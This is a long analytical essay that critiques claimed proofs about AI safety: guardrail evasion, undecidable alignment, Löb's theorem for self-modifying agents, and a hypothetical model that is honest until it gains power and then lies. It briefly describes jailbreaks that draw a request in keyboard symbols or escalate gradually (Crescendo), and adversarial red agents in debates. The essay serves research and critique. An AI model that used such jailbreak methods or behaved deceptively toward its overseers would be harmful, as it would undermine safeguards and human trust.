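*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies Chaitin's theorem to guardrails, the filters and rules meant to stop a language model from answering harmful prompts. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the article in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026.

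The preprint starts with a policy Π and the set Γ of all prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A system is aligned with the policy if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the unacceptable ones. A checker *C*(*T*, *p*) outputs 1 if *p* is a valid proof of the statement *T*. Theorem 2 states that for any checker there is a truth *T* for which it accepts no proof. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy". The proof takes four steps:

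1. Γ is infinite, because an attacker can lengthen any blocked prompt with harmless text, such as a question about the weather followed by "Ignore this".
2. For a prompt *x* in Γ and a number *n*, let *T* be the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*". For each *n*, this is true of infinitely many prompts in Γ.
3. Write an algorithm that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of *T*. Its length is a constant plus about log₂ *n* bits, which is less than *n* when *n* is large.
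4. If this algorithm ever output an *x*, then *T* would be false for that *x*. So the checker never accepts a proof of *T*, even though *T* is true of infinitely many prompts.

This is Chaitin's proof with prompts in place of strings. Before the theorem, Vassilev gives a different example of a truth to check, "*x* is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable". The proof swaps it for a statement about the length of algorithms and never gets back to whether anything blocks *x*. So the two sentences to compare are:

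- **Proved:** for every checker, there are a blocked prompt *x* and a number *n* such that no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs *x*, and the checker accepts no proof of this.
- **Concluded:** for every policy, some harmful prompt gets through.

If a filter blocks every prompt, Γ contains all prompts and the proof works unchanged. But no harmful prompt gets through, so the conclusion does not follow.

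A filter like this can still be useful. A bank could offer an assistant that accepts only "balance", "opening hours" and "freeze my card", and customers would get some use out of it. Theorem 2 applies to the bank's filter because it blocks infinitely many prompts. Such filters may not be aligned in Vassilev's sense, since they also block acceptable prompts. But Theorem 2 would also be true of a perfect filter, one that blocks every harmful prompt and no harmless one, so the theorem can't be a reason to think that no such filter exists.

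Step 3 is also a problem because the algorithm needs a way to find the prompts in Γ. If Γ contains the prompts that the guardrails block, the algorithm can find them by running the guardrails, but then nothing in Γ gets through. If Γ contains all the harmful prompts, the algorithm needs a method that finds exactly those, which is close to what Vassilev wants to prove impossible. The algorithm could go through all strings instead, but then the proof is just that of Chaitin's theorem, which doesn't involve guardrails.

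A different theorem partly supports the conclusion. If a system with unlimited memory and time carries out every request, a prompt can ask it to run a certain program and, if the program stops, print instructions for making a bomb. The reduction that Alfonseca and colleagues used also shows that no filter that always finishes can correctly sort all such prompts into harmful and harmless. But a filter that blocks every prompt of this form misses none of the harmful ones.

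In its June 2026 news release, NIST states the conclusion even more strongly, claiming that every AI system has some prompt that gets past its guardrails and that attackers only need to find it. The release quotes Vassilev as saying that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust. But a single rule that blocks everything is a finite set, and no prompt gets past it. A finite set of rules can also cover infinitely many cases. For example, the filter that removes the word DELETE from every reply works however the user phrases the prompt, and Vassilev counts checks on a model's output as guardrails.

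Vassilev also gives a more general theorem, Theorem 4, which covers all truths instead of just truths about blocked prompts. It does better on this test because its proof and conclusion both concern what a checker can verify. However, Vassilev then concludes that there are truths AI systems "will never be able to prove", which no longer refers to a particular checker. An AI system could switch to a stronger theory.

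### The version for finite context windows

Real models have finite context windows, so Vassilev offers Theorem 3, which makes the same claim about a finite set of prompts. Its proof has two cases.

In the first case, *T* is false for every prompt in the set. This always happens when *n* is large enough, because for any prompt there is a program that just prints it. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of *T*. But to satisfy the theorem, *T* would have to be true and impossible for the checker to verify. Here *T* is false, so the checker is working correctly when it rejects every supposed proof of it.

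In the second case, *n* has to be smaller than the complexity of some prompt and larger than the search algorithm, and there may be no such *n*. A window of one million tokens holds about four million characters, or 4 megabytes, so no prompt has a complexity much above that. The search algorithm has to contain the guardrails to go through Γ, and a guardrail that is a neural network with 100 million parameters takes up about 200 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

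For statements like *T*, the claim about "any checker" is false when the set of prompts is finite. Only finitely many of these statements are true, so one possible checker contains a list of them all. Nobody could write that list, but a theorem about every checker must also hold for this one.

### Why the advice is still good

Vassilev's practical advice is that red teams, people whose job is to attack the system, should look for new harmful prompts before real attackers find them, and developers should keep updating the guardrails in response. Organisations should also plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

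This seems right, and the article gives evidence for it elsewhere. Vassilev describes an attack that got past guardrails on bomb-making by drawing part of the request with keyboard symbols. Another attack, called Crescendo, starts with harmless prompts and escalates over a conversation by referring back to the model's replies. He also cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time.

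He also has a plausible explanation of why guardrails fail. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and you can't tell which from the sentence. This explains the failures much better than anything in the appendix.

How widely the advice applies depends on whether it rests on the attacks or on the theorem. If the theorem implied what Vassilev concludes, red teams would have to keep working forever on every system, including the bank's assistant with three commands. The attacks show only that current chatbots and agents need constant testing, and a future design may or may not need less. They also suggest that a developer who can manage with a very restricted system should consider building one.

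### From halting to misalignment

In the second article, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, April 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues say they have proved that perfect alignment of AI agents is "mathematically unattainable". They argue that since misalignment is inevitable, people should make use of it by running many agents with different goals that keep one another in check. They call this artificial agentic neurodivergence.

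The proof is in the *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*. It concerns convergence. An agent converges if, for every input, its outputs settle down to a stable answer as it goes on training or adapting. It diverges if the outputs for at least one input never settle. The proof is a reduction from halting:

1. Take any Turing machine *M* and any input *x*.
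2. Build an agent that simulates *M* on *x* and keeps changing its output while the simulation runs.
3. If *M* halts, the agent gives the same output from then on.
4. The agent therefore converges if and only if *M* halts on *x*, so an algorithm that decided convergence for all agents would solve the halting problem.

This is correct for agents with unlimited memory. But Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then extend the result to the agent they built "and by extension, any LLM AI agent" (an LLM is a large language model). This repeats the mistake of applying a result about all programs to a single program. An agent that always answers HELLO converges. So does a language model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier conversations that always picks its highest-scoring token, because it gives the same answer to the same input every time. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence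 Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Melo and colleagues, more carefully limits the claim to an arbitrary model and adds, "The keyword here is arbitrary."

The property changes as well, since the proof is about convergence and the conclusion is about alignment. Four small agents show that neither implies the other:

| What the agent outputs | Does it converge? | Is it harmless? |
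|---|---|---|
| HELLO every time | Yes | Yes |
| DELETE every time | Yes | No |
| HELLO and GOOD MORNING in turn, forever | No | Yes |
| HELLO and DELETE in turn, forever | No | No |

A separate reduction could show that alignment is undecidable over all agents, much as Alfonseca and colleagues showed for harm. That result would not imply that any particular agent is misaligned.

The next step is from "undecidable" to "uncontrollable". Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that AI behaviour is "ultimately unpredictable, irreducible, and uncontrollable", and that the same proof shows steering it is impossible. Their own construction provides a counterexample. Suppose the agent simulates Antihydra, a six-state machine that nobody has proved to halt or to run forever. The agent alternates between "yes" and "no" while the simulation runs, and outputs only "yes" if the machine ever halts. Nobody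 knows whether this agent converges. But anyone can control it by switching it off, or by adding a line that makes it output only "yes" after a thousand steps, which ensures that it converges.

The supplement also contains an argument from Gödel's theorems. According to this argument, an AI that works within a formal framework will meet true statements that the framework cannot prove, so it will have to rely on rules of thumb and will behave unpredictably. Any attempt to constrain it supposedly brings in a larger framework, which is incomplete too. But showing that an AI obeys a constraint requires a proof of only one statement. An incomplete theory can still prove, for example, that a machine never orders more than 10 milligrams of a drug.

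King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) presents the result as showing that a sufficiently powerful AI "will inevitably explore behaviours we didn't predict or plan for". CSER's reply to Alfonseca and colleagues applies here too. Developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

Hector Zenil, the senior author, is more moderate in interviews. In Dolan (2026), *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment*, he calls perfect, permanent alignment "too strong an ideal" and says the result does not mean that AI safety is hopeless. He recommends caution about promises that advanced AI will be perfectly controllable in every circumstance. Undecidability supports part of this sensible advice, because no developer can have a method that always finishes and approves exactly the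 safe agents. But he also maintains that some misalignment is unavoidable in sufficiently general systems, which the proof doesn't establish.

The article seems to have received press coverage but no published technical reply. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* calls the proof the sharpest statement of the argument so far, but questions the experiment.

### The ten debates

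In the experiment, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical questions, such as whether to restrict free speech to fight misinformation and whether anyone who is suffering should have a right to euthanasia. One set of debates used mostly proprietary models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini and Grok. The other used open models, whose weights anyone can download.

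Each configuration included "red agents", which tried to disrupt any agreement. Among the proprietary models, a human expert played this role. Among the open models, the red agents were Mistral-OpenOrca, which argued aggressively against putting humans first, and TinyLlama, which proposed extreme measures such as government by AI. The agents took turns, and the red agents stepped in 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through each debate. A debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row, or 45 minutes. The analysis covered 1,029 comments in all.

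Their main measure is an Opinion Stability Index for each comment, weighted 0.4 for meaning, 0.3 for complexity and 0.3 for emotional tone. A sharp drop in the index counts as a change of opinion, and two other scores determine whether that change is attributed to a red agent.

The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions, and their comments formed at most five clusters of similar meaning. The open models changed their opinions much more often, and their comments formed more than twelve clusters. Red agents influenced most of the other open models, although the general tone became positive again after each disruption. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open group is more diverse and therefore more resilient.

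The index may not measure opinions. Its meaning component compares a comment with a weighted average of the seven comments before it, so an agent that repeats its view after the others have moved on can look unstable. Its complexity component estimates Kolmogorov complexity from blocks of four bits. Only sixteen such blocks exist, and almost any long paragraph of English contains all of them. The score is then a fixed sum plus the logarithm of each block's count, so it mostly reflects the comment's length.

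The cutoff for a "change of opinion" is the median score for the topic minus half the interquartile range. If the scores are spread symmetrically, about a quarter of them fall below this cutoff even if no one has changed their mind. The cutoff must also stay between 0.3 and 0.7, which can reduce that share.

It is also too easy for a comment to count as influenced by a red agent. One of the two scores averages closeness in time and similarity in meaning, and anything above 0.6 counts as influence. In a debate of 50 comments, the comment right after a red agent's gets about 0.8 for timing, so a similarity of just over 0.4 is enough. Two comments on the same question could easily be that similar without one influencing the other.

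The comparison between the groups also has problems. One group had one human provocateur and the other had two AI ones, which, according to the supplement, probably explains some of the difference. Neither group ran without a provocateur, so there is no baseline. LLaMA, the "proprietary" model that changed its opinion most often, has weights that Meta publishes, and the supplement lists a version of it among the open models.

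### Whether the debates support the theorem or the proposal

King's College London introduces the experiment with the words "To test the theory", but no outcome could have counted for or against the theorem. The theorem rules out an algorithm that decides convergence for every possible agent, and that algorithm would be impossible however many agents in the debates settled on one view. The debates could only test the separate claim that real agents can't be steered. They are evidence against that claim, since the open models were easy to steer and the guardrails kept the proprietary models fairly steady.

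The proposal to use many different agents doesn't depend on the theorem, so it could be good even though the proof fails. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues compare it to an ecosystem in which no species takes over. They worry that a model with strict guardrails would be hard to correct if it were already on the wrong course, and Zenil points out that consensus is not the same as safety. These concerns are reasonable, and people use independent auditors and second medical opinions for similar reasons.

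However, the experiment didn't test whether diversity prevents harm. The reported results cover only what the agents wrote, and they include no case of one agent stopping another from doing something harmful. The main finding is that two agents arguing for extreme positions influenced most of the others. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but it could just as well be a warning that a few bad agents can corrupt a group.

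They also argue for diversity mathematically, saying that the probability of all *n* agents behaving harmfully at once falls exponentially as *n* grows, if their objectives are "orthogonal". Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of turning harmful, independently of the others. The probability that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the probability that at least one does is 65%, and it rises as more agents join. Which probability matters depends on whether the other agents can stop a harmful one, which the calculation doesn't address.

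Independence is also doubtful. The supplement itself suggests that the models' similar answers may come from shared biases in their training data, which different instructions wouldn't remove. The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) says it will test the exponential claim on current models, but its experiment couldn't do so because it never varied the number of agents.

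A better experiment would give the agents a shared task with real opportunities for sabotage, such as managing a simulated company's accounts, and instruct one of them to steal. The researchers could then vary how different the other agents are, keep their number and ability the same, and count how often the theft succeeds. A lower success rate in the more diverse groups would be evidence for the proposal.

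## Test the arguments about systems that reason about themselves

Gödel's theorems seem most relevant to AI when a system has to judge reasoning like its own, such as when it designs its successor. Any proof that the successor is safe has to be carried out in some theory, and no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Some writers have concluded that a machine cannot fully trust its own reasoning, or that people cannot trust a machine that reasons as well as they do.

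### A safe program that standard mathematics cannot prove safe

The usual foundation of mathematics is ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. The earlier program that searches a theory's proofs for a contradiction could search ZFC's proofs and call HarmHumans() if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, this program is safe, but ZFC cannot prove that the program is safe.

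People have built programs like this, without the harmful instruction. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* announced a 7,918-state Turing machine in 2016, built by his student Adam Yedidia. It tests a statement about graphs, which is easier to program than a search through proofs. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists much smaller machines. The record fell four times between October 11 and October 21, 2026, partly with the help of ChatGPT and Claude, and is now 215 states. The 215-state machine searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Leaving out that axiom doesn't change which machines one can prove to run forever.

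The example is contrived. Aaronson wrote that nobody would ever find such a program by chance, even with a computer the size of the observable universe trying random programs for billions of years. But this doesn't show that unprovable programs are rare, since there may be much smaller ones that look nothing like a search for contradictions. He has conjectured that 20 states are enough, but so far researchers have only proved that five are too few.

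A developer who found this program inside a product could make it safe without settling whether ZFC is consistent, either by deleting the call to HarmHumans() or by adding a time limit. For any fixed number of steps, ZFC can prove that the program does no harm within that many steps, because the run is a finite calculation.

The developer can even leave the program unchanged if they use a stronger theory, such as ZFC with the extra axiom "ZFC is consistent". Anyone who relies on ZFC for safety proofs already assumes that it is consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that a program that only returns DELETE never returns DELETE. Conversely, suppose ZFC is consistent and proves that some program never returns DELETE. If the program did return DELETE, the record of that run would be finite, so ZFC would also prove that the program returns DELETE, contradicting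 its consistency. ZFC's proofs of this kind of safety are therefore all correct if and only if ZFC is consistent. An engineer who accepts such proofs in general has no good reason to worry about the program that searches for a contradiction.

There is also a safe program that the stronger theory cannot prove safe. BusyBeaverWiki lists one such program, a 493-state machine, for a theory that adds to ZFC an axiom about very large infinite sets. No single theory proves the safety of every safe program, but for each safe program there is some theory that does.

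### Löb's theorem

The engineer can simply assume that ZFC is consistent. A machine that accepts only what it can prove in ZFC cannot, and Löb's theorem shows how little it can prove about the reliability of its own proofs:

**Let *F* be an effectively listed theory that contains enough arithmetic. If *F* proves "if *F* proves *A*, then *A*", then *F* proves *A*.**

The proof is short if we start from Gödel's second theorem:

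1. Suppose *F* proves "if *F* proves *A*, then *A*".
2. Let *F*′ be *F* with the extra axiom "*A* is false". From this axiom and step 1, *F*′ proves that *F* does not prove *A*.
3. If *F* does not prove *A*, then adding "*A* is false" to *F* produces no contradiction, because a contradiction would amount to a proof of *A*. *F*′ can carry out this reasoning as well, so *F*′ proves that *F*′ is consistent.
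4. By Gödel's second theorem, *F*′ must then be inconsistent. So "*A* is false" leads to a contradiction in *F*, which means that *F* proves *A*.

If *A* is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second theorem again.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that build other AI systems. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

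Suppose an agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in *F* that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent first has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance without doing all of the successor's thinking itself. It knows only that the successor won't take an action *b* unless *F* proves that *b* is safe. To conclude that *b* is safe, the agent needs *F* to prove "if *F* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe" for every possible *b*. By Löb's theorem, *F* would then prove that every action is safe, including calling HarmHumans(). A consistent *F* does not prove that, so the agent never builds the successor.

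This is the Löbian obstacle. Removing it by letting agents trust their own kind of proof without limit would be a mistake. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button, and each day it hands over to an identical successor. With unlimited trust, the agent can reason that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that a later agent will, so it need not press the button today. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

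The obstacle affects one design, an agent that needs a proof before it acts and considers its successor safe only because the successor needs one too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such agents are not utility maximisers. An agent that compares expected results can build a successor because the successor will probably do well. The book adds that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Language models don't search for a proof before each action, and their developers decide whether to release a new model largely by testing it.

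Even an agent that insists on proof can approve some successors. If a successor sends all its orders through a component that caps doses at 10 milligrams, the agent can prove in *F* that no order will exceed the cap, without trusting any of the successor's own proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another way, which is to let the second agent think but not act. In the simplest case, the second agent hands over a complete proof, and the first agent checks it line by line and so has its own proof. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean that it isn't allowed to change some parts of the code. But the first agent has to approve every action, so the second can never work independently.

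### Weaker theories and shorter proofs

Another response gives each successor a slightly weaker theory. Let *F*₀ be *F*, and let each *F*ₙ₊₁ be *F*ₙ with the added axiom "*F*ₙ is consistent". An agent that uses *F*₁₀ can prove that *F*₉ is consistent, and therefore that the safety proofs of a successor using *F*₉ are correct. That successor can approve one that uses *F*₈, and so on down to *F*₀.

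So the agents lose some deductive power with each generation, and after ten successors the chain ends. This may not matter much in practice, because one can start with *F*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ just as easily, and ordinary engineering proofs need far less than *F*₀ if *F*₀ is ZFC. The decline can also be avoided in principle. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* notes, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

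*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead drops an assumption about self-knowledge. Löb's theorem requires that whenever *F* proves something, *F* also proves that it has done so. The agents in this logic don't always know whether they know something, so Löb's theorem can't be derived for them. This describes people better than software, because a program that has found a proof can check that it has found it. An AI that works by proof would therefore satisfy the assumption even if its designers didn't want it to.

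Real agents can search only for proofs up to some length, but this limit does not remove the obstacle. For any fixed length, *F* proves "if *F* has a proof of *A* this short, then *A*", because one can check every proof up to that length. But this takes as long as the successor's search, so the agent gains nothing by delegating. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem which implies, roughly, that no general argument avoids this work. If a single proof in *F* shows that each statement in a family is true whenever *F* has a short proof of it, then *F* already proves all but finitely many of those statements, however generous the limit on length.

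Critch's theorem can also be used to design programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it finds a reasonably short proof that the other will. From the code alone, one can prove that if there is such a proof that both cooperate, then both do. Critch's theorem then implies that this proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate. Earlier programs had to test whether the opponent's code was the same as their own, so a trivial difference could stop them from cooperating. Critch's programs don't have this problem, but they still have to show each other their code. The theorem also doesn't provide a general reason to trust the programs'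 proofs, because it only helps with statements that become true when someone proves them.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, use randomness to avoid the contradiction. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability above one half?", even about programs that use the oracle themselves. A program could ask this about itself, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. When the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, so this program can output 1 half of the time without contradiction. In Lawvere's scheme, swapping 0 and 1 changes both digits but leaves a fair coin flip unchanged.

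Agents with a reflective oracle can reason about other agents that are as powerful as they are, but they are not computable. No program can act as a reflective oracle, because it would also solve the uncomputable problem of consistent guessing, which Aaronson used in his proof of Rosser's theorem. Programs can only approximate a reflective oracle, and they can't determine how close the approximation is at any stage.

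Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is computable. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain it using bets. By the usual standard, a reasoner's probabilities are irrational if a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the reasoner would accept but is certain to lose money on. That standard is unfair if the bookmaker knows every logical consequence of the reasoner's beliefs, since nobody can work them all out. Logical induction therefore requires only that the reasoner is not easy to exploit, where "easy" depends on how much computation the bookmaker needs.

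A reasoner that meets this standard eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to every theorem. It also learns to expect that *F* contains no contradiction up to any length that a program can specify. It can therefore be confident in *F* without a proof of consistency, much as a mathematician is. This confidence falls short of certainty, and the reasoner's guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything. The known algorithm is also much too slow to be useful.

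The main part of *Understanding Trust* returns to tiling. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to rewrite itself. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in.

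One version of the theory can lead an agent into a trap. Suppose it has to choose twice between a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably presses red on the other occasion, it will press red now, even though it would do better if it could rewrite itself to press green both times. The theorems have to assume there are no such traps.

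The most interesting theorem is about an agent that knows its later choices will follow the same rule but doesn't know what those choices will be. Under several assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that each modification changes only one later choice. Another is that the agent never underestimates how good its best later action will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. They describe their results as sketches and expect even the next improvements to be "woefully unrealistic". The theorem also doesn't depend on what the agent values, so an agent with harmful goals would have no reason to change them either.

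### The Lucas–Penrose argument

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's first theorem shows that the human mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out his reasoning. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a formal theory, and if the theory is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence *G*. Lucas claims that a person can see that *G* is true, and so can do something the machine can't. If someone builds a new machine that includes *G*, Lucas finds that machine's Gödel sentence. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in books from 1989 and 1994, and concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

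If this were right, no AI could ever match human reasoning completely. But the step "a person can see that *G* is true" is doubtful. Anyone who follows Gödel's proof can see that *G* is true *if* the theory is consistent, but the theory also proves this conditional statement. To conclude that *G* is true, the person has to know that the theory is consistent. It seems reasonable to claim this knowledge for ordinary arithmetic, but Lucas needs it for whatever theory might describe the person's own mathematical reasoning. If there is such a theory, then by Gödel's second theorem the person cannot prove its consistency using that reasoning, and neither can the machine. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas published the argument.

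Lucas replied that people give up a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would keep producing both halves. He also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. Neither reply seems sufficient, because people can hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing, and an assumption can be necessary and still be false.

Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the mind might be a machine so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley had already offered a sentence for Lucas himself, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. People may therefore have the same kind of limitation that Lucas found in machines.

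### Panigrahy and Sharan on accuracy and trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, avoid Lucas's mistake by making the disputed assumption part of their theorem. They define three properties of an AI system that can either answer a question or say "don't know":

- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer.
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
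- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system has all three. In the simplest case, a system *A* always finishes, gives the same answer every time, and has to determine whether programs halt. The proof constructs a program that *A* can't handle:

1. As in the halting proof, write a program *P* that runs *A* on *P*'s own code, loops forever if *A* answers that *P* halts, and otherwise stops. An accurate *A* never answers that *P* halts, so *P* stops.
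2. Anyone who trusts *A* can use step 1 as a proof that *P* halts.
3. *A* cannot say that *P* halts, and it would be wrong to say that *P* doesn't. It has to say "don't know".

A more complicated program works even if *A* answers at random or sometimes never finishes. Another version has a time limit of *T* steps. If *A* has slightly fewer than *T* steps to run, it must abstain on some question even though the answer has a short proof. So the result also applies to finite machines.

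Giving probabilities instead of definite answers doesn't help either. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if the probability that it answers "halts" is within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. They then build a program that runs the system many times on the program's own code to estimate how often the system answers "halts". The program loops if the estimate is more than half and stops if it is less. A calibrated system has to abstain every time, although the program halts with at least 99% probability.

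These proofs are correct, but the person's advantage comes from assuming that *A* is accurate. People who trust an inaccurate system can use the same reasoning to "prove" that *P* halts when it actually loops. Without the assumption, the person has proved only that *P* halts if *A* is accurate, and *A* could print that too. *A* can't print "*P* halts" without the condition, because *P* would then loop.

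The person does know more than *A* if there is a separate proof that *A* is accurate. For example, *A* might answer only when it finds a proof in ordinary arithmetic, which ZFC proves to be sound. A person who uses ZFC can then prove that *P* halts with no further assumption. But a second AI system that uses ZFC can prove it as well, so this advantage over *A* is not unique to people. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that an improved version of *A* would fail on a new program built from the improved version. Similarly, a program built from both *A* and the second system could make both fail, but a third system could solve that program.

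People also fail this test. Suppose *A* is a mathematician whose colleagues trust her never to give a wrong answer. The program asks her whether it will halt, loops if she types "yes", and stops if she types anything else. Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so she has to type "don't know", although her colleagues can prove that the program stops. By the paper's standard, she is not capable of human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, but their definition requires a system to match every human on every problem, which no accurate and trusted human could do.

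They accept that the result is about the worst case and that such a system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". To avoid ever being wrong, the system has to say "don't know" about a program designed to contradict its answer, which seems a minor drawback.

### What the change of terms concedes

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, had a more alarming title, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025). It concluded that a safe and trusted AI system cannot be an AGI system. The central proof was the same as in the 2026 version, and "safe" meant that the system never makes false claims, which the 2026 version calls "accurate".

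That is not what people usually mean by safety. A system that gives correct instructions for making nerve gas is safe by this definition, and a chess program that misjudges a harmless position is unsafe. The word "accurate" fits the proof much better, and the change is effectively a concession that the theorem did not show a conflict between safety and general intelligence.

Replacing "AGI" with "human-level reasoner" concedes less. "AGI" usually means a system that is about as capable as a human across many tasks. A system that could do every human job but had to abstain on one program built from its own code would not have counted as AGI in the first version, and it doesn't count as a human-level reasoner in the second, although it would be one in any ordinary sense.

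The definition of trust also changed. In 2025 it meant that people scientifically accept or assume that the system is safe. In 2026 the definition became relative to a particular group of people, which makes it clearer that only those who share the assumption can use the proof.

The 2026 version also proves a theorem more closely related to safety. The first version had only suggested that such a theorem was possible. The theorem concerns a system *A* that checks whether other programs ever enter a harmful state. The proof uses a program like *P* that enters a harmful state only if *A* answers "harmless". An accurate *A* never certifies this program, so the program is harmless, and people who trust *A* can prove it. But the theorem assumes that *A* itself never enters a harmful state, so it can't be evidence that harmless AI systems are impossible. If *A* were a real safety monitor, its failure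 to certify this program wouldn't matter, because nobody needs a program built only to contradict the monitor.

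## Test the arguments from infinitely many possible behaviours

The proofs about self-reference all construct a special sentence or program. Another kind of impossibility argument starts instead from the fact that people can test an AI system in only finitely many situations, while infinitely many ways of behaving fit the results.

The philosopher Marcus Arvan has turned this into a claim of proof. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises for Scientific American a paper he published in the journal AI & Society, and calls alignment "a fool's errand". He compares two functions that a language model might have learned:

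- tell humans the truth;
- tell humans the truth until I gain power over them at midnight on January 1, 2026, then lie to achieve my goals.

Both produce the same outputs until that date, so no earlier test could tell them apart. The date has passed without a takeover, but the argument works just as well with a later date.

### Arvan's argument step by step

1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to infer what a model has learned mostly from its outputs and the activity inside its network.
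2. These observations are finite and cover a tiny part of the situations the model could face.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit them equally well, because each can diverge at a different later time.
4. So however much evidence there is, the model is far more likely to be misaligned than aligned.
5. So nobody can reliably align a model or find out what it has learned.

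Arvan calls the number of possible prompts "uncountably large". This is false in Cantor's sense, because prompts are finite texts and therefore countable, and a fixed context window leaves only finitely many. The number of functions is finite too, since a network with the 1.75 trillion parameters that Arvan mentions, stored at 16 bits each, has at most 2^(28 trillion) settings. Correcting this only slightly weakens the argument, because nobody could check that many functions one by one either.

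The main problem is step 4, which infers probability from the number of possibilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so infinitely many possibilities can't all be equally likely, and together they may be very unlikely. Suppose someone initially assigns probability 1/2 to "always honest", 1/4 to "lies from day 1", 1/8 to "lies from day 2", and so on. After ten honest days, infinitely many of the lying functions still fit the evidence, but the probability of "always honest" has risen to 99.9%.

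Someone else might give 1/2 to "always honest" and 1/2 to "lies once it has power". However many days the AI is honest without power, this person's probabilities stay at 1/2. Arvan is right that such tests can't help here. But the two people differ only in their starting probabilities, and we can't work out whose are better by counting functions. That depends on how training works and on what researchers can find inside the network.

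### Grue and quaddition

Arvan draws on two older puzzles. In 1955 Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first seen after *t*.

Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. "Green" seems simpler to us because its definition doesn't mention a time. But people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the colours swapped) would have to define green as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards.

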